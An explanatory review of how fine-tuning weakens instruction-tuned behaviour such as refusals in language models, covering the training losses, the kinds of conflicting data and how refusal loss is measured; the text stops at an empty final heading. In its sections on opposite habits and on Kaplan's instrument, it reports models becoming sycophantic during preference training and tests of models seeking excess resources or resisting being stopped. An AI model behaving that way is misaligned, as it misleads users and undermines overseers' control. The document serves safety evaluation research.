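# How fine-tuning on rejected or contradictory responses weakens instruction-tuned behaviour in language models

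## What instruction tuning teaches and how later training can conflict with it

Instruction tuning turns a language model from a program that continues text into an assistant that answers requests. Developers train the model on examples of good answers, from which it learns habits such as doing what the user asks, keeping to a requested format, explaining at a certain length and declining some requests. Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, can train it further, which is called fine-tuning. Many companies do this to adapt a model to their own field. When the new example answers differ from the earlier ones, the old habits can weaken. Erosion means any such weakening, intended or not. It can occur even when the data contain nothing harmful, and one explanation is that tuned models tend to revert towards their original training.

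### From base model to assistant

Training begins with plain text. A program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model learns to assign a probability to every possible next token. The resulting base model encodes a great deal of knowledge, but it may respond to a question with a list of similar questions, because some web pages continue that way. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

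Their remedy, developed at OpenAI, set the pattern for later work. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the team trained the base model GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts paired with good answers written by contractors. Contractors then ranked alternative outputs for some 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to adjust the fine-tuned model so that its answers earned higher predicted rewards. Human raters preferred answers from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

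Many current pipelines put a simpler method, direct preference optimization (DPO), between SFT and reinforcement learning. The Allen Institute for AI uses this order for its open models in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025), and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan et al., 2026) follows the same order. Both teams publish a copy of the model from each stage, so outsiders can see what each stage added or removed.

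In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) tested how much of an assistant's competence comes from supervised fine-tuning by training base models on answers without the instructions. Human raters found 87% to 97% of the resulting answers from Llama-3.1-8B acceptable, depending on the training set, compared with 93% to 99% after ordinary instruction tuning. The raters rejected 95% of the untuned model's answers. Ordinary tuning on the largest of the three training sets lowered the model's average on six tests of knowledge and reasoning from 59.9 to 56.2.

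In these experiments, SFT mostly taught a way of responding to a base model that already understood instructions. The instructions did matter somewhat. GPT-4, acting as a judge, preferred the ordinarily tuned version in about 60% of comparisons, and An and colleagues found that its winning responses often had a format better suited to the request. It is less clear whether the finding applies to today's pipelines. An and colleagues used between 1,000 and 52,000 examples, whereas the first SFT phase of Instella-MoE used about 2.9 million, with written-out reasoning and a lot of mathematics, science and programming. Data on that scale may well teach skills as well as a way of responding.

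Refusal is one of the habits that instruction tuning adds. The model declines a request, sometimes with a reason, because its training examples declined similar ones. Models learn this from few examples. When An and colleagues added between 100 and 500 safety examples to 1,000 ordinary ones, models trained on only the answers refused nearly as often as models trained on both requests and answers.

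### The two losses

A loss is a number that training tries to make smaller. For a prompt $x$ and a target response $y$ of $L$ tokens, the SFT loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$ of the target, and $y_{<t}$ for the target tokens before it. $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to that token after the prompt $x$ and the earlier target tokens. A target token to which the model already gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Training therefore changes the model much more when the target is text it was unlikely to write than when it is text it would have written anyway. The formula has no term for the answer the model used to give, but the probabilities of all possible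 responses sum to one, so raising the target's probability lowers the combined probability of the others.

Preference training works on pairs. In the design of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the SFT model writes two responses to one prompt and a person marks the better one. The chosen response is $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$. For either of them, let

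$$g_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

be its gain in log-probability over a reference model. The DPO loss for one pair is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g_\theta(y_w) - g_\theta(y_l)\,]\big),$$

and training lowers the average of this loss over all pairs. Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of a whole response, the product of its token probabilities. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the positive constant $\beta$ sets how firmly training holds the model to the reference. At the start the model and its reference are identical, both gains are zero, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. It falls as the chosen response gains on the rejected one. Pairs that the model still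 orders wrongly carry the most weight in each update.

The comparison with the reference model uses KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For next-token distributions $p$ and $q$, it is $\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$, where $v$ ranges over every token in the vocabulary. It is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical, grows when $q$ gives little probability to tokens that $p$ favours, and generally changes when $p$ and $q$ are swapped.

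Reinforcement learning from preferences maximises a reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the reward equals $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss uses the remaining difference between the two log-ratio terms, so it needs no separate reward model.

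The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, measured relative to the reference model. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that driving the probability of the rejected response towards zero is therefore enough to minimise the loss, even if the probability of the chosen response also falls. In an experiment that *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports on Pythia-410M, a small open model, standard DPO lowered the log-probability of chosen responses by 11.90 and that of rejected responses by 26.35. The gap widened by more than 14, so the training was succeeding by the measure that DPO optimises.

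Either loss can change all of the model's weights or only a small addition to them. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each original weight matrix, adds the product of two thin matrices to it, and trains only those two. It uses fewer computing resources, and it tends to teach the model less but also disturb its existing abilities less. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) taught new facts to three small assistants. With LoRA, the assistants gained 5 points on questions about those facts and lost 14 on general tests. When all the weights were trained, they gained 15 and lost 28.

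### Four kinds of conflicting response

A conflicting response is a training target that differs from what the instruction-tuned model was taught to say. It may differ in policy, truth, quality or form. These kinds of conflict are worth distinguishing because an experiment on one provides little evidence about the others.

Suppose a school has tuned a mathematics tutor to withhold answers and explain how to find them. When a pupil asks whether 91 is prime, it replies, as trained, "I'll leave the answer to you. Divide 91 by 2, 3, 5 and 7. If one of them goes in exactly, it isn't prime." Someone then fine-tunes the tutor on a different reply to the same question.

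| Kind of conflicting response | Example | Difference from the trained reply |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected response from a preference pair | "I'll leave the answer to you. Divide 91 by every number from 2 to 9 and see if one goes in exactly." | Slightly lower quality: the method works but wastes effort |
| Opposite policy | "No. 91 is 7 times 13." | Gives the result that the tutor was taught to withhold |
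| False or bad answer | "I'll leave the answer to you. Divide 91 by 2, 3 and 5. If none goes in exactly, it is prime." | Keeps the policy, but the method leads to a wrong result |
| Correct answer in another form | "Try 7." | Sound advice without the explanation |

Real datasets mix these cases. As the first row shows, a rejected response need not be contradictory. The label records that the response lost one comparison, but it is often a competent answer that follows the same policy as the winner. In the original DPO design, both responses come from the same model, so there is no reason to expect them to follow different policies about what an assistant should do. Ren and Sutherland (2024) likewise remark in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that both responses are often reasonably good.

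Fine-tuning a model only on preferred responses can also make rejected ones more probable. In a pilot experiment for ORPO, their preference-training method, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small base model, on the chosen responses in HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons between assistant answers. They left the rejected responses out of the training but tracked their probability, which rose along with that of the chosen responses and sometimes exceeded it. They attributed this to the supervised fine-tuning loss, which has no term that penalises rejected responses. The missing penalty explains why nothing stopped the rise, but not what caused it. The more likely cause is that chosen and rejected responses resemble each other, so learning to write one polite, relevant reply makes other such replies more probable.

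Ren and Sutherland later repeated this kind of measurement on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters over several epochs, or passes through the data. The probability of rejected responses rose slightly at first and then fell, while that of chosen responses kept rising. Rephrasings of the chosen responses followed the same pattern as the rejected ones. The ORPO pilot is therefore best read as an observation about a small model early in its tuning.

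Pairs of responses close in quality are also less typical than they were, because some developers now deliberately pair strong responses with much weaker ones. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took chosen responses from Qwen3-32B and rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller. They had found that more SFT on the larger model's responses made their own model worse, but that the same responses were useful when each was paired with a much weaker one. Liu and colleagues used pairs built in the same way for Instella-MoE. A "rejected" response can therefore be almost as good as the chosen one or plainly bad, and a result about training on rejected responses means little without knowing how the pairs were built.

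The idea behind these wide gaps comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which argues that a model can learn from the difference in quality within a pair even when neither response is as good as what it already writes. Geng and colleagues filtered a public preference set down to answers from models weaker than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which averages 63.9 on eight benchmarks. SFT on the chosen answers cut that average to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. Even a chosen response can therefore conflict with what a model has learned, if the model already writes better ones.

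In a toy version of the experiment, Geng and colleagues counted the bold section headings in answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which averaged 5.9 per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs where three headings were preferred to two raised it to 81, far more than any answer in the training data had, and reversing the preference lowered it to 1.1. When both answers in a pair had the same number of headings, the average barely changed. SFT moved the model towards the example answers, whereas DPO moved it in the direction that led from the worse answer to the better one.

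The gains on real benchmarks were much smaller, at around half a point, but they depended on which answer in the pair was preferred. When Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller model from the same family, the average rose by 0.4 points; when they reversed the labels, it fell by 0.7. Training the model to prefer the weaker of two competent answers therefore did some harm, but its performance did not collapse. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) extends the positive result to reasoning, where pairs from two weak models improved the trained model about as much as pairs from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1.

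However, models do not always learn much from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) examines a setting in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the model being trained generates the rejected ones. In that setting, DPO gave nearly the same results as SFT on the chosen responses alone.

### Losing an ability, not displaying it, and learning the opposite

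A fine-tuned model may score worse than before for at least three reasons. For example, a maths tutor model trained to give explained hints might no longer be able to work out how to test whether a number is prime, which would be a lost ability. It might instead reply only "Try 7" but explain the method well when a pupil insists, which would mean it still has the ability but no longer shows it by default. Or it might have learned the opposite habit of giving the answer to pupils who wanted only a hint. The model would fail a test for explained hints in all three cases, although each probably needs a different remedy.

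The study by Shi and colleagues is a fairly clear case of models keeping an ability they no longer show. They fine-tuned assistants on short, correct answers about new facts, which conflict with earlier tuning mainly in form. Scores on four benchmarks that require a written answer then fell by 35 points on average. On one of these, IFEval, which tests instruction following with constraints a program can check, the typical response shrank from 190 words to 20. One model, asked for a letter to a friend, wrote a single sentence. Yet the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, moved by only 0.4 points when the researchers read off the probabilities of the answer options and asked for no writing. This is good evidence that the knowledge survived, but weaker evidence about long chains of reasoning, because a multiple-choice test hardly exercises them.

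Real loss is harder to demonstrate, because a low score may only mean that the ability has become harder to reach. One possible case comes from Instella-MoE, before it was trained as an assistant. Liu and colleagues trained the base model on long documents, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 77.1 to 62.8. Training on a further 20 billion tokens, from a mixture rich in mathematics and code, raised the score to 81.5. The need for more training suggests that some skill had gone, though a much smaller fix might also have restored the score, in which case "lost" would be too strong a word.

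A model can develop an opposite habit without any data that openly teach it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracks how often Olmo-3-7B agrees with users just to agree. The rate more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning, although the preference data were neutral about such agreement. DPO on pairs of responses from a stronger and a weaker model produced more of it than DPO on pairs selected by a judge model. The model's abilities need not suffer, since it may agree with a user even when it can identify the user's error.

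## How the loss of trained behaviour is measured

Most studies of the loss of trained behaviour report a harmful-compliance rate, which many papers call an attack success rate. It is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers rather than refuses. Researchers give the model a fixed list of requests before and after fine-tuning, sort the replies and compare the two shares. Sorting is the difficult step. People can read a few hundred replies, but a study of many fine-tuned models produces hundreds of thousands, so researchers use programs to sort them, and different programs use different criteria for harmful compliance. Other measures include whether a reply keeps to a word limit and how far the model's probabilities have moved, but these also have limitations.

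### Phrase matching

The method that needs the least computation searches each reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and counts a reply as a refusal if it contains one and as compliance otherwise. It always gives the same result for the same text, but models often refuse in other words. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compares a list of 31 phrases with human labels on 200 replies from 32 models. The list missed 41 of the 94 refusals, though 93% of the replies it marked as refusals were correctly marked. A small model trained to recognise refusals, which comes with the benchmark SORRY-Bench, did much better. Its agreement with the human consensus was 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The human raters agreed with one another at 0.81.

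The size of the error in phrase matching depends on the replies. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), phrase matching agreed with people on 90.0% of replies to another set of prompts, against 96.3% for a trained classifier. This variation complicates research on the loss of trained behaviour because fine-tuning changes how a model writes. If a model still refuses but has learned to use different words, it will seem to have stopped refusing.

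Phrase matching can also count a response as a refusal when it isn't one. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested a base model using the chat format of its instruction-tuned version. That format begins with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions for the model. The base model repeated parts of those instructions, and the phrase-matching program counted the repetition as refusal.

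A related tool scores replies by counting words associated with harm, so it can rate a refusal as more harmful than a dangerous answer. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes one that also matches "harm" inside "harmless". It gives 30 to a polite refusal that mentions harm and illegality, and 0 to a dangerous answer that uses none of the listed words. The average harm score can therefore fall when fine-tuning replaces refusals with harmful answers.

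### Judge models

A judge model reads the reply, usually along with the request, and decides whether the reply is harmful. It can recognise an unusual refusal, but its verdict depends on a definition of harm that the researchers may never have stated. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight evaluators to the same replies from two Llama models under attack. The evaluators included phrase matching, three classifiers and four sets of instructions for GPT-4o. One of the researchers also labelled 1,040 of the replies by hand.

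All eight evaluators rejected 918 of the 1,040 replies and accepted 10. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that the human rater considered harmful. Evaluators can therefore agree on most replies overall but disagree on most of the harmful ones. The harmful-compliance rate was 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other according to the human labels, and ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% according to the evaluators.

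Some of the gaps between automatic and human labels come from different definitions of harm. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 harmful replies from Llama-3, and 14 of those 16 answered requests for misinformation, such as fake news. Other gaps are errors. OpenAI's moderation tool, which was given only the reply, flagged 34 harmless replies from Llama-3, most of them refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. As a result, the HarmBench classifier made Llama-2 look weaker and the moderation tool made Llama-3 look weaker, although the human labels showed little difference. The measured rate also depends on the threshold. On one judge's scale from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted and 1.3% when only 5 did.

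Large effects were more reliable across evaluators than small ones. Every evaluator in the study by Wan and colleagues scored the stronger of two attacks far above the weaker, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 points. A jump from near zero to 90% after fine-tuning is therefore believable under almost any evaluator, but a change of two or three points may be due to the choice of evaluator.

LLM judges are also less reliable on text unlike the text they were validated on. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports an audit against 6,442 human-verified samples in which judges did only slightly better than chance, on average, at assessing replies to adversarial prompts. One cause it identifies is a change in the model being tested, and fine-tuning is such a change. Reliability also varies with the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026)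 found judges better at spotting explicit content such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

### One reply under five rules

Suppose a developer fine-tunes an assistant on multiple-choice science questions, where every target answer is a single letter. A tester then asks it how to alter the amount on a gift certificate, and it replies "C". Whether this reply counts as a loss of trained behaviour depends on the scoring rule.

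| Rule | Verdict on "C" | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | Compliance | The reply contains no refusal phrase |
| Refusal phrases and a minimum of ten characters | Not compliance | The reply is too short |
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | Often unsafe | Probably because the exchange is unlike its training data |
| Judge instructed to treat incoherent replies as safe | Safe | The instruction covers the case |
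| A person | Incoherent | The reply neither declines nor helps |

The ten-character minimum comes from *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), and the judge's instruction comes from *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026). The Llama Guard verdicts come from *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, in which Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that the classifier marked many one-character replies as unsafe.

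If the model answers "C" to 100 harmful requests, phrase matching gives a harmful-compliance rate of 100%, and adding the length rule lowers it to 0%. Both figures are misleading, because the model hasn't helped with any of the requests, but it has also stopped explaining why it declines and probably can't answer ordinary questions either.

### Refusal of safe requests and instruction following

A model can score perfectly on harmful requests by refusing everything. XSTest therefore includes 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, along with 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program, for example, contains a violent word but is harmless. If a model refuses fewer of the safe prompts but just as many of the unsafe ones, it has become better at telling the two apart, whereas a drop in both suggests that it refuses less in general. XSTest does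 not measure the quality of the replies, so the model that answers "C" to everything would score perfectly on the safe prompts because it never refuses them.

The usual test of instruction following is IFEval, in which a program rather than a judge checks the replies. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, fine-tuned several assistants on invented news articles and recorded drops of roughly 8 to 15 points in their IFEval scores. The program checks only what it can count, so a reply of the right length in the right format passes even if it is false or useless, and a model whose only change is that it writes shorter replies can fail many items.

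### Distance from the earlier model

The KL divergence between a fine-tuned model and the model it started from needs neither a judge nor a list of correct answers. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, proposed measuring it on prompts $x$ from the new task $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)\big].$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ the fine-tuned one. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the loss of earlier abilities followed a single curve when plotted against this quantity, whichever training method they used. The curve accounted for 96% of the variation in a toy experiment with a small image classifier and 71% with language models. A developer can track this quantity during training without testing every old skill. In the language-model experiments, the starting model, which they call the base policy, was an assistant that had already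 gone through instruction tuning.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship between KL divergence and lost performance. The correlation was 0.52 across models, methods and datasets, which corresponds to about a quarter of the variation. In a comparison of just two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, a larger divergence did not always go with more forgetting.

There is also a mathematical guarantee, though a loose one. *TMS* (2026) proves that for any score $f$ between 0 and 1,

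$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[f]\,\big| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x))}\Big].$$

The left side is the change in the average score. If two models give nearly the same probability to every possible response, their average scores on any test will be close. But the divergence in this formula covers whole responses, so it grows with their length. Across 48 ways of fine-tuning a Mistral model, *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that most produced a divergence of between 0.02 and 0.3 per token, and that helpfulness collapsed above that range. Even at 0.02 per token, the total divergence for a 100-token response is about 2. The bound on the change in score is then also about 2, although the score can change by at most 1. The theorem is therefore almost no use for limiting the change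 in score after ordinary fine-tuning, and the evidence for KL divergence as a warning sign has to come from experiments.

Researchers can also measure a tuned model's distance from its pretrained base model, which can help show whether it is reverting. Movement away from the tuned starting point and towards the base model is consistent with reversion. If both distances grow, the model is changing in some other way. Neither distance shows which habit has changed, and the comparison with the base model depends on the prompt format, because the base model never learned to treat a chat prompt as a conversation.

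### VISAGE

The measures described so far are taken after fine-tuning, but Peng and colleagues wanted to estimate beforehand how easily a model would lose its refusals. They added random changes to the weights of four open assistants and found that the models kept refusing under small changes but abruptly stopped under larger ones. Their score, VISAGE, measures the average depth of the "safety basin", their name for the region of weights in which a model keeps refusing.

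To compute it, they choose a random direction and rescale it in each layer $i$ to the size of that layer's weights:

$$\hat d_i = \frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i\rVert}\,\lVert\theta_i\rVert .$$

Moving the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta+\alpha\hat d$ with $\alpha = 0.1$ then changes every layer by a tenth of its own size. The harmful-compliance rate of the altered model, in per cent, is $S(\alpha)$, or $S(\alpha,\beta,\dots)$ when there are several directions. The score is

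$$\text{VISAGE}=\mathbb{E}_{\alpha\sim\mathcal U(-a,a),\;\beta\sim\mathcal U(-b,b),\dots}\big[S_{\max}-S(\alpha,\beta,\dots)\big]\quad\text{subject to } S<S_{\max},$$

where $\mathcal U$ means that every value in the range is equally likely, $a=b=0.5$, and $S_{\max}=100$. In practice the team varied one direction at a time and averaged the results for three.

For example, if four altered models answer 0%, 0%, 20% and 100% of harmful requests, the condition $S<S_{\max}$ excludes the fourth model. The remaining margins are 100, 100 and 80, so VISAGE is their average, 93.3. Because the formula excludes models that answer every harmful request, a narrow basin can score as well as a wide one. Peng and colleagues suggest width as a separate measure for future work.

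There is little evidence that the score predicts anything. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 85.32 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5 scored 73.26. After both had trained on the same ten harmful examples, Llama-2 answered 85.2% of 520 harmful requests and Vicuna answered 89.2%. With 100 examples, the figures were 95.4% and 96.7%. The model with the higher score answered fewer harmful requests, as predicted, but the comparison covers only two models, and both lost nearly all their refusals. The paper gives Vicuna a score of 77.37 elsewhere, so the score may be uncertain by several points.

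Another limitation of the score is that it depends on the system prompt. Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1's score fell from 74.11 to 20.78 when the researchers removed its default system prompt. The score is also based on random changes to the weights, whereas fine-tuning moves them in particular directions. Peng and colleagues note that a random direction is nearly at right angles to the path training takes, so a model could withstand random changes and still be easy to retrain. The score is calculated from $S$, which came from phrase matching and so also has that method's faults.

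### Harm over five epochs of harmless training

Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested how far conclusions about fine-tuning on harmless data depend on the set-up. They trained four small assistants, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-4B and Qwen-3-8B, separately on five datasets. These were Alpaca (general instructions), GSM8K (school mathematics), Science10k (science questions with worked reasoning), ARC (multiple-choice science questions) and BoolQ (true-or-false questions about a passage). They repeated the training with four LoRA settings, using small matrices of rank 16 or 64 attached either to two kinds of attention weights or to all linear layers. Each run lasted five epochs, and saving the model after each epoch gave 400 models in total.

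Each model answered 1,840 harmful questions from four sources: 700 from BeaverTails-Eval, 500 from BeaverTails-Intent, 440 from SORRY-Bench and the 200 unsafe prompts of XSTest. Llama Guard 3 classified the replies as harmful or not. For the Alpaca models, the SORRY-Bench judge also classified replies by whether they complied with the request. The team also measured accuracy on the four tasks with checkable answers, reasoning that a developer would choose settings by accuracy and that a model's safety matters little if nobody would deploy it.

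Harmfulness generally rose during the first two epochs and then fell, while accuracy kept improving. Both 8B models ended close to their starting levels of harmfulness. Qwen-4B, which initially gave harmful replies to 27.0% of the questions, generally became safer, and only Llama-1B ended worse on average. Measuring harmfulness after one epoch would therefore have shown more damage than measuring it once the models had trained to their best accuracy. Vishnubhotla and colleagues do not know why the models recovered.

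The exceptions came mostly from the datasets with very short answers. In the most accurate version of Qwen-4B trained on ARC, the share of replies that Llama Guard judged harmful rose to 48.7%, and in the corresponding Qwen-8B it rose from 6.8% to 35.8%. The researchers read the replies and found that the models were answering open questions with single letters or words. Llama Guard had labelled these short replies harmful, although they reflected a loss of ability rather than a loss of safety. For Qwen-4B, judged harmfulness also rose with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under another language model, here GPT-2.

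Even when the replies were coherent, the choice of benchmark could determine whether a model appeared more or less harmful after fine-tuning. Llama-8B trained on GSM8K ended well below its starting harmfulness on SORRY-Bench but above it on BeaverTails-Intent.

The compliance and harmfulness judges also gave different results on the Alpaca models. Compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, since a model can respond to a dubious request with something harmless. For Llama-1B, harmfulness often fell between the first and fifth epochs while compliance rose.

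### Variation between seeds and between replies

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), published a year earlier by a team from the same institute, reports that harm did not recede with further training. The team trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B for five epochs on Alpaca and on Dolly, another set of general instructions. The harmful-compliance rate on SORRY-Bench rose, then kept rising or stayed high. Part of the disagreement with the later study may come from the judge. Fraser and colleagues counted compliance, which also rose for Llama-1B in the later study. The two teams also used different learning rates, which may have contributed to the disagreement.

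They mainly studied how much chance affects the results. They repeated each run with five random seeds, numbers that fix the random choices made in training, and tested the resulting models at two temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At 0 it takes the most probable one, and at 0.7 it sometimes takes others. Harmfulness rose above the starting level in every case, for both models, both datasets and both temperatures, but the amount varied. After four epochs on Dolly, two Llama runs that differed only in their seed complied with 73% and 82% of the harmful requests.

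The higher temperature raised the average for Llama and made no clear difference for Mistral. Repeated tests of a single model also varied, generally more after fine-tuning than before. The direction of the effect is therefore reliable for these two models, but a single run isn't enough to tell whether one dataset or defence is a few points better than another. Fraser and colleagues describe both starting models as instruction-tuned but link to the pages of the pretrained versions, which leaves some doubt about how much trained refusal the models had to lose. In a smaller test through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, the rate for GPT-4o-mini fell.

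Refusals are unstable even without fine-tuning. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful prompts to four assistants of 7 to 12 billion parameters, running each prompt 20 times per model, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label. Even at temperature 0, where the replies should be identical, 5% to 12% of prompts got more than one, partly because of small numerical differences in the hardware.

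Some of the variation in labels came from the judge. Qwen 2.5 gave identical replies all five times for 154 prompts, but the judge labelled them inconsistently for 9 of the prompts. A second judge agreed with the first on 89.1% of replies from two of the models (kappa 0.62). When Larsen kept only the replies on which both judges agreed, the share of prompts with inconsistent labels fell from 26.8% to 17.5%.

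For Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single reply matched the majority label of all 20 replies for 92.5% of prompts. Agreement rose to 95.1% with three replies and 97.8% with ten. Using one reply per prompt changes the overall rate by less than 7.5 points, because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel. The mistakes matter more for claims about particular prompts or categories. Labels were by far the least stable for requests for copyrighted text, probably because the models' training left it unclear whether to refuse such requests.

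### An instrument with stated error rates

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calculates that it would take about 4,000 independent replies from each model to tell reliably whether a rise in bad answers from 0.4% to 0.9% after fine-tuning is a real change. Many studies collect far fewer. Kaplan's instrument uses checks taken from laboratory practice and is meant to detect changes in stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests, which the paper calls dispositions.

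The evaluation has three sets of prompts. The first tests whether the model would take more resources or access than its task needs, and the second tests whether it accepts being stopped or modified. These two sets have 30 questions each, and every question is worded six ways. The third set has 35 harmful requests. A classifier labels every reply as aligned or not aligned. Drift is the difference, in percentage points, between two versions of a model in the share of replies labelled aligned. The statistics treat all six wordings of a question as one observation because the replies to them are not independent.

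Kaplan first calibrated the measurement by comparing every model with itself. Two rounds of replies from an unchanged model should show no drift. On the questions about resources, they differed by an average of 0.6 points across 40 models and configurations. The 95% confidence intervals wrongly indicated a change in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. Relabelling the same 600 replies gave the same label 98.5% of the time. The classifier contributed between 2% and 16% of the noise in the comparisons, and most of the rest came from randomness in the models' replies, so adding questions would improve precision more than improving the classifier would.

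The evidence that the labels are correct is weaker. On replies that took a clear position, the classifier agreed with reviewers 96% of the time, but the sample had only 60 replies. An AI assistant read all 60, and a person read 20 of them. On harmful requests, the classifier agreed with the reviewers in 71 of 72 cases.

The instrument's resolution is the smallest drift it would detect 80% of the time, which equals 2.8 standard errors. Halving it takes four times as many questions. On the questions about resources, the resolution was about 3 points for Qwen3.5-9B when it reasoned in writing before answering. It was about 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen3.5-9B without reasoning and for Llama 3.1 8B. On the 35 harmful requests it was between 11 and 23 points, so a typical short refusal test would detect only large changes.

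Kaplan then trained both models on medical advice with a known share of subtly harmful answers. When 75% of the answers were harmful, Qwen drifted by only 1.2 points on the questions about resources if it reasoned first, which is within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the same trained model drifted by 30.4 points. A safety test result therefore applies only to the setting in which the test was run. Averaging also hid a change in a preliminary run over seven dispositions, where the overall score did not move detectably although the answers about resources had worsened by about 18 points.

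### Controls

Every comparison should include the unmodified model, run on the same machine with the same settings. Published scores are a poor substitute, since Kaplan saw one unchanged model's scores vary by up to about 3 points between servers.

A control run on harmless data separates the effect of the data's content from the effect of further training. It uses the same number of examples and the same settings, and ideally the same questions with harmless answers. In Kaplan's experiments, training on correct medical advice alone lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points for Llama and by 31 points for Qwen without reasoning. With only the unmodified models for comparison, researchers would have attributed that loss to the bad advice.

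When the data under study are already harmless, a different control is needed, such as the model's own answers. Fraser and colleagues had Llama-1B answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions and then trained it on those answers. Harmfulness stayed far below the level reached with the original human-written or published answers, and after one epoch on the Dolly questions it was lower than before training. The loss therefore came mainly from something in the original answers that was new to the model, not from the fine-tuning process itself.

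A study needs several training seeds because asking one fine-tuned model more questions doesn't show how another run would have turned out. If the study uses a temperature above 0, it also needs several replies to each question, because the same model's replies can vary.

A coherence check should accompany any harmfulness score. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity, which detects stray letters and broken text. Fluent replies to the wrong question would still pass, so someone should also read a sample of the replies. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also suggest rewriting the safety questions as multiple choice for a model that now answers only in that form.

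Measuring the loss also requires more than one benchmark and judge, and a small set of human labels to check the judges against. The labels should cover replies from both the original and the fine-tuned model. Kaplan argues that a judge's errors cancel in a before-and-after comparison as long as they stay the same, which is a good reason to use the same judges before and after fine-tuning. But the errors can change, as they did with the one-letter replies. Fine-tuning had changed the text so much that Llama Guard made new errors, which appeared in the results as harm.

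## Theoretical accounts of why conflicting training weakens earlier tuning

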